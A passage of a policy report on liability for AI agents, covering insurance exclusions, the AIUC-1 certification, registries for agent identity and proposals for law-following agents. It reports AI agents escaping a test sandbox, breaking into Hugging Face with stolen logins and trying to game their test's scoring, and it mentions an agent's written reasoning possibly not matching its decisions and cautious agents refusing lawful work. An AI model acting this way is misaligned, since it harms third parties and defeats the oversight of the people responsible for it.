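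Insurers have begun to exclude AI from other policies too. In 2025 Berkley introduced an "absolute" exclusion for three other kinds of policy, including errors and omissions, which covers professional mistakes. The exclusion applies to almost any use of AI by the policyholder. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November 2026 exclusions were spreading through errors and omissions policies more generally. Fenwick considers cyber insurance the most stable source of cover for now, because many insurers treat an AI-assisted break-in much like any other. But cyber policies were not designed for every kind of bad output, so a company could hold four policies and still have no cover for its agent's mistake.

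An exclusion can influence a company's conduct even though it requires nothing. A wealthy company that loses its cover has to pay for its agent's mistakes itself, so it has more reason to supervise the agent. A company with too little money to pay damages gains little reason to be careful, and its victims lose the insurer that might have paid them.

### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC offers companies a way to insure their agents. According to Fortune (2025), it launched with a standard, independent audits and liability insurance priced by how safe the system is. The standard, AIUC-1, applies to a particular agent together with the tools, data and permissions it uses.

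The 15 July 2026 release has 51 requirements in force. AIUC lists them in *Response to Consultation*, its submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

| Group | Requirements | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Stop the agent from exceeding its authority |
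| Safety | 12 | Test the agent before putting it to work |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe use of connected tools |
| Accountability | 15 | Tell users when they are dealing with AI |
| Society | 2 | Guard against use in cyberattacks |

Some of these are product rules, such as testing before release, while others, such as the duty to disclose, are close to operating rules. AIUC gives the example of an agent that might pay an unauthorised refund. The company would limit the tools the agent can use and the amounts it can pay, and record each action. A tester would then try to make the agent exceed those limits.

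Several safeguards are optional, including flagging risky outputs for human review and letting people intervene while the agent is working. Human approval of sensitive actions is a supplementary control, so a company could certify an agent that pays refunds without asking anyone first. eBay's ban on unreviewed orders is stricter on this point.

Certification works as follows:

1. The company chooses which agent to certify. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest.
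2. AIUC's staff look for gaps in the company's safeguards and help to close them.
3. An accredited outside auditor examines policies, settings and records, while AIUC runs the technical tests.
4. AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate.
5. AIUC repeats technical tests every quarter, and the auditor returns every year.

Schellman says the assessment usually takes four to eight weeks. A certificate can go out of date between audits if the company switches its agent to a new model or gives it access to a bank account. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that financial companies should reassess their agents after such changes.

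The July 2026 release also sets two requirements for agents that write code. The first covers passwords and digital keys, which a user may paste into a request and an agent may then copy into a program that others can read. Companies should scan for them and keep them out of the finished code. The second covers unsafe programming habits, such as telling a program to download a package of code that doesn't exist, or one whose name closely resembles a popular package. An attacker can publish malicious code under that name, so the standard suggests checking that the package exists and avoiding known lookalikes.

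### Policies on sale

In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, announced the first AIUC-1-based insurance policy for voice agents. ElevenLabs said its agents had gone through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. The insurance covers risks such as an agent giving a customer wrong information. ElevenLabs did not publish how many tests the agents failed, the premium or the most the insurer would pay.

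Even if an agent passed all 5,835 tests, and the tests were a random sample of the situations it would meet, statisticians could say with 95% confidence only that it would fail less than about once in 1,950 cases. That could still mean around 500 failures in a million similar cases. Most real customers are less hostile than testers, so the true rate might be much lower, but attackers may also try things the testers did not.

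Other insurers sell cover without AIUC's certificate. Armilla (2026) raised the limit on its AI liability policy to $25 million per organisation in January, with backing from Lloyd's. Armilla says the policy covers losses to other people from an agent's wrong decisions and from its failure to pass a problem to a human. It also covers property damage and some regulatory investigations. *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, a promotional article, puts the limit for policies sold with AIUC's certificate at up to $50 million. The insurer CFC has added explicit AI wording to some existing types of policy. These companies advertise what they cover more readily than what they charge, so outsiders can't easily check how much a safer agent saves its owner.

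### How a premium could act as a rule

Suppose a company's refund agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss. Certification costs $8,000 a year and halves that chance. The insurer charges the expected loss plus 25% for expenses and profit.

| | Not certified | Certified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of loss in a year | 2% | 1% |
| Expected loss | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Premium | $25,000 | $12,500 |
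| Cost of certification | $0 | $8,000 |
| Total yearly cost | $25,000 | $20,500 |

The company saves $4,500 by getting the certificate, so it has a reason to follow the standard before anything goes wrong. An insurer could also refuse to cover uncertified agents or require human approval of refunds over $500. Those conditions would work much like rules, but only for companies that wanted the insurance.

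Like the driver with $500 in assets, an uninsured company with only $100,000 to lose would gain little from taking care. Certification would save it $1,000 a year in expected losses, far less than the $8,000 cost.

A low policy limit would also weaken the incentive. If the policy paid at most $250,000, the certification discount would fall from $12,500 to $3,125, and a company that cared only about its premium would not pay $8,000 for a certificate.

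### Few claims and fast-changing models

To set that discount, the insurer has to know that certification halves the risk. Suppose it insures 500 certified companies and 500 uncertified ones and receives 5 claims from the certified group and 10 from the other. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because even if certification made no difference, the certified group would have 5 or fewer of the 15 claims about 15% of the time by chance.

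A motor insurer can wait for more crash data, but if an AI insurer waits for more claims, the agents involved may no longer be in use. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year. Companies can give more responsibility to agents that complete longer tasks, so last year's claims may not predict next year's losses well.

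Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to use test results as a partial substitute for claims. They also suggest adjusting prices for a system's design and safeguards, and working with model developers to track how policyholders use AI. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) similarly tries to link an agent's observed behaviour, its working conditions and its customers' exposure to the loss figures insurers need. With these methods, insurers could respond to a new model within days. But they would still need real claims to learn whether agents that do well in tests cause fewer losses.

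### When one fault hits many policyholders

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose 1,000 certified companies each pay the $12,500 premium from the earlier example, or $12.5 million in total. Each has a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a given year, so the insurer expects 10 claims. If the losses are independent, a year with more than 20 claims should occur less than once in 500 years.

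Suppose that six of those ten claims come from unrelated mistakes, and the rest of the risk comes from a faulty update to a model that many of the companies share. Such an update happens once in 100 years and affects 400 companies at once. That adds an average of four claims a year, so the overall average is still ten. But in the year it happens, the update costs the insurer $400 million, or 32 years of premiums.

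Agents face this danger because many rely on the same few models. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers. Agents that share a model can fail together, as Waymo's cars did in San Francisco's power cut.

Insurers could respond by limiting what they pay for any one event. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) suggests that reinsurers, which insure other insurers, could treat the failure of a widely used model like a named storm and cap the total payout. Reinsurers could also exclude such failures and require insurers to buy separate cover for them. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude failures at model providers for now. That would protect insurers, but it would leave a shop without cover when a failure at its model provider caused losses for many businesses at once.

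Trout and colleagues describe a scenario in which an AI catastrophe causes about $100 billion of direct damage. A $50 million policy would cover 0.05% of that. They compare the catastrophe to the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which insurers withdrew terrorism cover until governments helped to provide it. If insurers withdrew from AI in the same way, the wider economic loss could run to trillions of dollars. The scenario is not a forecast, and it comes from a report led by a company that sells AI insurance. The report suggests a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, bonds that spread the risk to investors, and government support for the largest losses.

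### AIUC's conflict of interest

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Zeltser calls this chain of incentives the most important concern about the standard. Zeltser cites the critic Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step. A company that sells certificates earns more when more customers pass, and AIUC's staff also help applicants prepare.

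Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks and other companies paid the agencies that rated their debt, which contributed to inflated ratings. AIUC's founders answer that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. A rating agency did not have to repay investors when a highly rated bond failed.

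The founders' answer holds only to the extent that AIUC bears the losses itself. The promotional article describes the policies as backed by insurance carriers, which suggests that other companies carry at least part of the risk. AIUC has less reason to be strict if it keeps the certification fees while another insurer pays most of the claims. That insurer would have a strong reason to check AIUC's work but might lack the skill, which could be why it relied on AIUC.

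Outside auditors provide another check, although the applicant chooses which accredited auditor to hire. Zeltser warns that auditors compete for repeat business and may promise to make the process fast and easy. Zeltser also says that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the applicant has considerable freedom to choose what the certificate covers. A company could certify a simple customer-service agent and leave out the one that moves money. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, tools and model versions the auditor examined, and to see the latest quarterly results.

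AIUC acknowledged its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and recommended that banks be free to use other standards. It also warned that relying on a few certifiers could create "correlated false confidence". If AIUC's tests missed a serious flaw, hundreds of certified agents might share it, and their insurers would have given them all the same discount.

### Proposals for compulsory insurance

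*Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, a report on American liability law, recommends requiring insurance for certain uses of AI. It also recommends strict liability for some AI harms, which would make a company pay even if it had taken reasonable care. The two proposals support each other, because strict liability wouldn't help the victim of a company with no money or insurance, and liability insurance pays only if someone is liable.

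Parliament has already extended Britain's compulsory motor insurance to one kind of AI system, the driverless car. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, more than 20 US states and the District of Columbia had adopted a model bulletin on AI from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners by spring 2026. The bulletin governs insurers' own use of AI to assess customers and claims, and does not require businesses to insure their agents. The paper proposes a further bulletin on telling customers whether a policy covers AI, excludes it or leaves the question open.

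Compulsory insurance would be harder to enforce for software agents than for cars. Massachusetts could withhold number plates from uninsured owners, but anyone can start an agent without registering it. A marketplace or payment network could ask for proof of insurance before admitting a business's agent, without needing a new law.

Lawmakers would also have to decide which agents need cover and how much. Requiring it only for agents that control large payments or attack software in security tests would target more serious risks without burdening people whose agents only compare train times. If insurers refused to cover the riskier agents, the law would in effect ban those agents unless the state created a shared insurance pool, as many states did for drivers whom insurers had rejected.

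### What insurers can control

Insurers cannot switch off an AI agent, so their refusal to cover it matters most when customers insist on insurance. ElevenLabs, for example, sells to large companies that may demand a certificate and insurance before they sign. A shopper who downloads a free agent is much less likely to ask for either, and criminals who use agents won't apply for insurance.

Insurers can learn more about an agent than most websites can, because they can demand records and tests before agreeing to pay. AIUC recommends keeping records of what an agent read, which tools it used and what a human approved. It advises against relying on the agent's written reasoning, which may not match how the agent reached its decision. But an insurer sees only its own customers, and a quarterly test can miss a change made the next day.

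Insurers bear losses directly, so they have a stronger financial reason to study agents than Cloudflare or Visa does. That reason doesn't extend to losses that exceed the policy limit or that the policy excludes. Even if a $25 million policy applied to Wolf River Electric's claim against Google, for example, it would cover less than a quarter of the amount.

People harmed by an agent usually have no contract with its insurer. They can sue the agent's owner and may eventually receive the insurer's money, but they have no say in the exclusions or tests. State regulators review many American policy forms, which gives the public some influence over insurers that it lacks over a private certifier. Trades Coverage found no replacement AI cover from "admitted" insurers, whose policies are subject to that review. For now, businesses that lose their AI cover may have to look for it where state officials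 have less control over the terms.

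## Registers, agent identity and public law, 2024 to 2026

An insurer or a court can make someone pay for an agent's damage only after someone identifies whose agent it was. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, did not know whose agent had broken into its systems when it announced the intrusion in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system and named no owner.

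### How two companies traced the agents to OpenAI

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, mostly between 11 and 13 July. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), about 700 agents took part. Outside investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could trick it.

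Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and had reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an internal alarm at OpenAI flagged unusual activity, but nobody there connected it with Hugging Face at first.

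OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the companies linked the break-in to OpenAI on 20 July by comparing records. OpenAI had found Hugging Face login details among files its agents had saved, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found one of OpenAI's server names during its investigation. OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July.

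### What a number plate would have added

If the agents had carried an ID that Hugging Face could look up, the company could have called OpenAI as soon as it found the intrusion. That would have saved several days, and OpenAI might have stopped the tests before 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to some of its own systems.

But the agents used stolen logins, and someone using stolen logins doesn't usually identify themselves. OpenAI also had little reason to register agents that it didn't expect to reach the internet. The server name in Hugging Face's records was the closest thing to a number plate, and like a plate, it could identify an owner only to someone who recognised it or could look it up.

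An ID would help more with agents that deal openly with strangers and then cause a loss. A shop that sells goods to an agent on credit, for example, needs to know whom to bill.

### California sues under old laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. Bonta alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without proper safeguards and misled the public about it. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

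Bonta sued under existing law, so he did not need a new law on agents. The suit relies on public nuisance, a legal claim against conduct that endangers the public, and on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids illegal, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

The state is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, a single defendant would owe $200,000, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size, but a different way of counting could lead to a much larger sum. Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Such an order would work like a product rule for one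 company, because the suit is mostly about how OpenAI tests its models.

A coalition of 15 states has demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

### Hadfield's proposal to register agents

In 2024 Hadfield proposed requiring anyone who deals with an AI agent to check its registration, much as employers must check that new workers are legally allowed to work. Either the register would name a person or company accountable for the agent, or the law would make the agent itself accountable.

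Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, compares the register to company registration. A person can sue a company without tracking down its shareholders because the company has registered an address where a court can deliver papers. Agents that act for days without supervision would need a similar record.

The duty to check would also give the state a way to stop an agent. If an agent broke the rules, the state could revoke its registration, and law-abiding businesses would have to stop dealing with it. Hadfield calls this a form of "off-switch". Number plates gave Massachusetts a similar power over uninsured owners. The state would need relatively few inspectors, because every bank and shop would do some of the checking.

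Hadfield also wants a register of the most advanced AI models, in which developers would confidentially tell the government about their models' size, training data and safety tests. This register would be closer to a product rule. The government could learn from it what a developer had built, but not which customer's agent had failed to pay a bill.

### The workshop's design

Hadfield and the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, held a workshop on 8 and 9 August 2026 with 25 participants from universities, AI labs, standards and regulatory bodies, and industry. Hadfield and colleagues describe the resulting design, which tries to make agents traceable without revealing their owners to everyone.

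| Part | What it contains | Who can see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pseudonymous identifier | A code that means little by itself | The business dealing with the agent |
| Registry record | The link between the code and a responsible person or company | The registry or a neutral third party, until a legal process opens it |
| Agent profile | The agent's models, test results and provider, its principal, and what it may do | Businesses that the agent permits to ask |

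The identifier is "pairwise", which in identity systems usually means that each business sees a different code for the same customer, so two shops can't combine their records by matching codes. A business can ignore identity, confirm only that the code is valid, or ask for particular details from the profile.

Suppose a walking club's agent orders 40 raincoats at $120 each from a small shop on 30 days' credit, and nobody pays the $4,800. The complaint might go as follows.

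1. Before the order, the club registers the agent and proves its own identity to the registry. The agent receives a code to show the shop.
2. The shop might not bother with an ID for one coat paid for by card. Because this order is large and on credit, it confirms that the code is valid and checks in the profile that the agent may buy on credit.
3. When the money doesn't arrive, the shop sends the code and a copy of the order to the registry.
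4. The shop asks a court to order disclosure. The neutral third party then releases the club's name and address, but not a list of its other purchases.
5. The shop sues the club, and the court decides under ordinary contract law whether the club owes the money. The profile helps the shop show that the agent had permission to buy on credit.

The design doesn't specify which legal process should be required. A court application may be worth the cost for a $4,800 claim, but hardly for one $120 coat, so small claims would need a cheaper process. The register also can't make a bankrupt club pay.

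Hadfield and colleagues think the scheme could start without new legislation or a new public body, because existing technical standards already support most of it. But in her own paper, Hadfield argues that private registries can manage relations only among their members and the parties to a transaction, and that protecting outsiders would require public registration. The two positions are compatible if a voluntary scheme comes first. Until public registration follows, though, a person whom an agent defames or hacks may find that the agent's owner never joined the scheme.

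### Copies, mergers and fresh starts

An owner can copy an agent 500 times in a morning, split it into different versions or merge it with another. Hadfield and colleagues want an ID system that records which agents came from which, and that works whether an agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. Hadfield argued in 2024 that the law often draws artificial boundaries of this kind. For example, a partnership must formally dissolve before it can disappear.

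The purpose of a record determines how detailed it needs to be. To claim damages, a victim needs to find the owner. With one code shared by all the OpenAI agents, Hugging Face would have known whom to call. To switch off a faulty agent, a registry has to know which other agents share the fault. Each copy could carry a family number and a number of its own. The registry could then revoke a single copy if someone had tampered with its instructions, or the whole family if the fault was in the shared model.

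Responsibility is harder to assign when two companies merge their agents. If the merged agent cheats a customer, each company may blame the other's half. A registry could require them to name one responsible company in advance, or hold both responsible if they don't.

An owner might also abandon an agent's bad record and start again. Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* that an agent could keep its skills and money while escaping the penalties attached to its old identity. They compare this to the use of shell companies that have nothing to pay with.

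Suppose an agent earns its owner $500 a month, and the owner could make $2,000 by having it take deposits and vanish. The owner has no assets a court could seize and fears only a 40% chance of losing the registration. If that would mean losing a year's income, the expected loss is $2,400, so cheating doesn't pay. If the owner could register a replacement within a week, the expected loss would be only about $50.

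Chaffer and colleagues propose credentials that an agent can't transfer, which would stop its owner from selling the agent's good reputation to a fraudster. But the owner could still discard the agent and register another. So the registry would also have to record bans against people and companies and share them with other registries, as American states do with suspended driving licences.

Chaffer and colleagues also compare agents to ships, which carry tracking devices and can be held liable under maritime law when their owners are distant or unknown. The comparison works better for identification than for enforcement, because a court can keep a ship in port until someone pays, but the owner of a seized agent may have another copy and so little reason to pay.

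### Privacy and agents that never register

A register of agents could become a record of what their owners buy, read and ask about. Hadfield and colleagues therefore want the register to collect little data, with clear rules about who may use it. Keeping names with a neutral third party would help, although thieves could attack that party too.

People who never use an agent could also lose some privacy, because they might have to prove that they are human. If a detector wrongly flagged 7% of human visitors, the low end of the range in the University of Bamberg study, a shop with 10,000 human visitors would ask 700 of them for proof. If the law punished shops for dealing with unregistered agents, cautious shops might ask everybody for proof.

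A criminal won't register an agent honestly, and an agent with no human principal may have nobody to register it. Hadfield's duty to check would make it harder for such agents to do business, if businesses recognised them as agents. The duty would do little against an agent that breaks into a computer without dealing with anyone.

Checks on agents make most sense where an agent needs something that few businesses supply. Hadfield and colleagues propose asking for more information before an agent opens a bank account, rents AI chips or has biological materials made. Banks already have to identify their human customers, so they have staff and procedures for it. A hacking agent that needs thousands of chips would have to pass such a check or steal the computing power, but a small agent running on its owner's laptop would have to do neither.

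### Who writes the standards for agent identity

A shop can check an agent's ID only if the agent and the shop's software use the same format. Several bodies are working on a common format, and AI developers play a large role in some of them.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which published the robots.txt standard, announced a working group on Web Bot Auth in October 2025 (*WG Action*, 2025). Another IETF group has adopted a draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*. The draft applies existing login and permission standards to agents, so that a service can check which agent is calling and what it may do.

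A third IETF group deals with how software finds an agent and learns how to contact it. Its charter, *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), leaves identity management and most questions of trust to others for now.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for standards that replace passwords, has one group working on how people can securely delegate tasks to agents and another working on payments by agents. The alliance says the first group's chairs at launch came from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, and its vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta, a company that sells login systems.

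The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, hosts two widely used protocols for AI agents. Anthropic created MCP to connect agents to tools, and Google created A2A to let agents exchange messages. In December 2025 the foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation, a body for agent software.

| Work | Positions counted | Held by AI developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IETF draft on agent logins and permissions | 6 authors | 2 (Amazon and OpenAI) |
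| IETF group on finding agents | 2 proposed chairs | 1 (Google) |
| FIDO group on delegating to agents | 6 chairs and vice-chairs | 4 (Google twice, Amazon and OpenAI) |
| FIDO group on payments | Chairs from Mastercard and Visa | 0 |
| Agentic AI Foundation, at launch | 8 top-tier members | 5 (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) |

These counts are only a rough guide to influence. Anyone can join the IETF's mailing lists, and its members formally take part as individuals. Telecoms companies are also pushing for more work there, and at an IETF meeting in July 2026, speakers from Nokia, China Mobile and Huawei argued for common agent protocols. The chairs said a new group could coordinate with the Linux Foundation's projects but not direct them, according to the minutes (IETF, 2026).

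Still, AI developers hold a much larger share of the positions in the FIDO group on delegation than car interests held on the committee that drafted the Uniform Vehicle Code. That may do little harm when the group is deciding how to format a signature, since everyone gains from a format that works. It matters more if the format determines what evidence a victim can get, because a developer has reason to prefer records that show what the user asked for over records that show how its software failed.

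NIST, the US government's standards agency, started its own initiative on agent standards in February 2026. Like those of the industry bodies, its standards are generally voluntary unless a law, a contract or a large customer makes them compulsory.

### What governments have asked of agents

Most American legislative work on AI has not been about how agents behave. Hadfield notes that state legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills by mid-2025, many of them about biased decisions. The United States had no AI register, while China had registers for algorithms and chatbots.

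In September 2026, 25 attorneys general asked Congress to regulate the most advanced models. Their requests, as listed by the California Attorney General, include compulsory federal oversight of safety tests, government-led investigations of incidents and respect for stricter state laws. Most of these measures would regulate how developers build and test models, not what an agent must disclose at a shop's checkout. Congress had passed no such law by early December.

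The European Union's AI Act also consists mainly of product rules. Hadfield traces its 2021 draft to product safety law, which regulates a product according to its uses and their risks. Legislators added duties for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, and the Act leaves much technical detail to industry standards bodies. This approach is hard to apply to an agent, which may book a flight in the morning and sort job applications in the afternoon, because those uses carry very different risks. The Act does contain something close to an operating rule, which generally requires developers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. But that duty protects people, so an agent that deals only with a shop's software may not have to reveal anything.

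Singapore has come closer to addressing agents directly. In January 2026 its technology regulator published a voluntary framework for companies that use them. It advises companies to limit an agent's access to tools and data in advance, decide which actions need human approval, test and monitor the agent, and train the people who use it. These are sensible operating rules for a company's own staff, but they don't give people outside the company a new right to compensation if an agent harms them.

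### Companies run by agents

Legal personhood lets an entity own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Corporations have it, and two governments are considering proposals for companies run by AI agents. According to Hadfield and colleagues, President Javier Milei of Argentina has proposed a bill, now before the Argentine Congress, for companies that humans own and agents alone operate. A July 2026 proposal in Delaware would create an "Artificial Intelligence Company".

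Hadfield's argument for personhood begins with a weakness in suing the human behind the agent. Courts usually hold people responsible only for harm they could have foreseen. If an owner tells an agent to make money and it invents a fraud nobody expected, the owner may escape liability. If the agent ran a company, the victim could sue the company and collect from its assets. Suppliers might also be more willing to deal with such a company if they could sue it for breach of contract.

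An agent-run company with only $500, however, would be as judgment-proof as the uninsured driver. An owner could set up ten such companies and close each one after it caused trouble. Hadfield therefore thinks agents with legal personhood would need assets or insurance to meet claims, along with rules on how their owners manage them. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that people might use personhood to shift their own liability to an agent.

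A state also has a financial reason to make its version attractive, because companies pay fees where they register. If one state required $1 million of insurance and another required none, cautious owners might accept the first, but owners who expected to cause losses would prefer the second, and their victims could live outside both states.

### The case that existing law is enough

Agents don't need to be legal persons for somebody to answer for them. Chaffer and colleagues list three existing grounds on which a principal could be liable:

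- Negligent selection would apply if a company chose an agent that it should have known was unfit for the job.
- Negligent supervision would apply if it ignored signs that the agent was misbehaving.
- Vicarious liability, which makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in their work, could apply if the company controlled the agent closely enough.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act already lets an agent make a binding contract for whoever uses it. California's suit shows that a state can bring a case over agents without deciding what kind of legal entity they are, although no court has ruled on the suit yet. A new law could make matters worse if it let owners blame the software.

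Existing law is strongest when the victim knows whom to sue and the defendant can pay. Both were true in OpenAI's case once it came forward. The law is weaker when the owner is hidden, poor or able to show that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. Legislatures could deal with the last problem by passing a law that makes owners or developers strictly liable, without granting agents personhood. Victims would still have to find the owner, which strengthens the case for registration.

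### Agents built to obey the law

Liability gives an owner a reason to stop an agent from breaking the law. *Law-Following AI* (2025) proposes that developers also build agents to refuse illegal orders. Under this proposal, agents would have legal duties but no rights, so they would not become legal persons.

The article calls the alternative an "AI henchman", an agent that serves its principal loyally and obeys the law only when that suits the principal. Suppose a company's agent could gain $1,000 by illegally copying a rival's customer list, with a 5% chance that the company is caught and pays a $10,000 penalty. The expected penalty is $500, less than the gain, so a henchman would copy the list, while a law-following agent would refuse. The proposal therefore makes the most difference where courts and regulators catch few offenders.

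Earlier writers mostly imagined programmers translating a few laws into computer code. Current models can read statutes and court decisions directly, so they could apply a much wider range of law and keep up with changes in it. *Law-Following AI* gives priority to basic criminal, constitutional and tort law rather than demanding perfect obedience to every rule, and it would let agents take some legal risk when the law is unclear. The case for requiring agents to follow the law is strongest when they do government work, because officials and governments often have immunity from lawsuits. Such an agent might have to pass a test before an agency could use it.

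One difficulty is that lawyers and judges disagree. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the appeals court rejected the trial judge's reading of the anti-hacking law within five months. An agent that checked the law in April might have refused an order it would have accepted in September. A cautious agent could also refuse a lot of lawful work.

The developer also has to make the training work. Breaking into Hugging Face was a clear case of lawbreaking, but the models involved were running with reduced safeguards for a hacking test. A requirement that covered only products on sale would not have applied to them. Still, a law-following requirement would let legislatures write the rules of conduct and leave developers to build agents that follow them. That division of work is closer to traffic law than to a developer's own list of forbidden acts.

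### How registries and states fare on the four tests

A registry's power depends on who runs it and whether the law makes businesses use it.

| Test | Private registry | Public registry with a duty to check | State government |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can it exclude agents? | From businesses that choose to check | From businesses that obey the law and recognise agents | Through laws and court orders, mainly within its borders |
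| Can it see what they do? | Registrations and complaints | Registrations and complaints | What complaints, subpoenas and company reports bring out |
| Does it bear the loss? | Very little | Very little | Some public costs |
| Does it answer to those harmed? | Mainly to its customers | Through courts and elected officials | To its voters and through its courts |

A private registry that charges a fee for each agent earns more by accepting doubtful applicants, especially if a competitor would accept them. AIUC has a similar conflict of interest with its certificates. A legislature could reduce the problem by making a registry pay part of a victim's loss whenever it can't produce a valid name and address. The registry would then have a reason to check documents before issuing a code.

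States have stronger powers than registries, but they often learn about agents from the companies they are investigating. According to Smalley, California complained that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A court can order a company to hand over more, and OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, where California's courts have jurisdiction. California would have much more trouble getting information from an anonymous owner who ran a freely available model on rented computers abroad.
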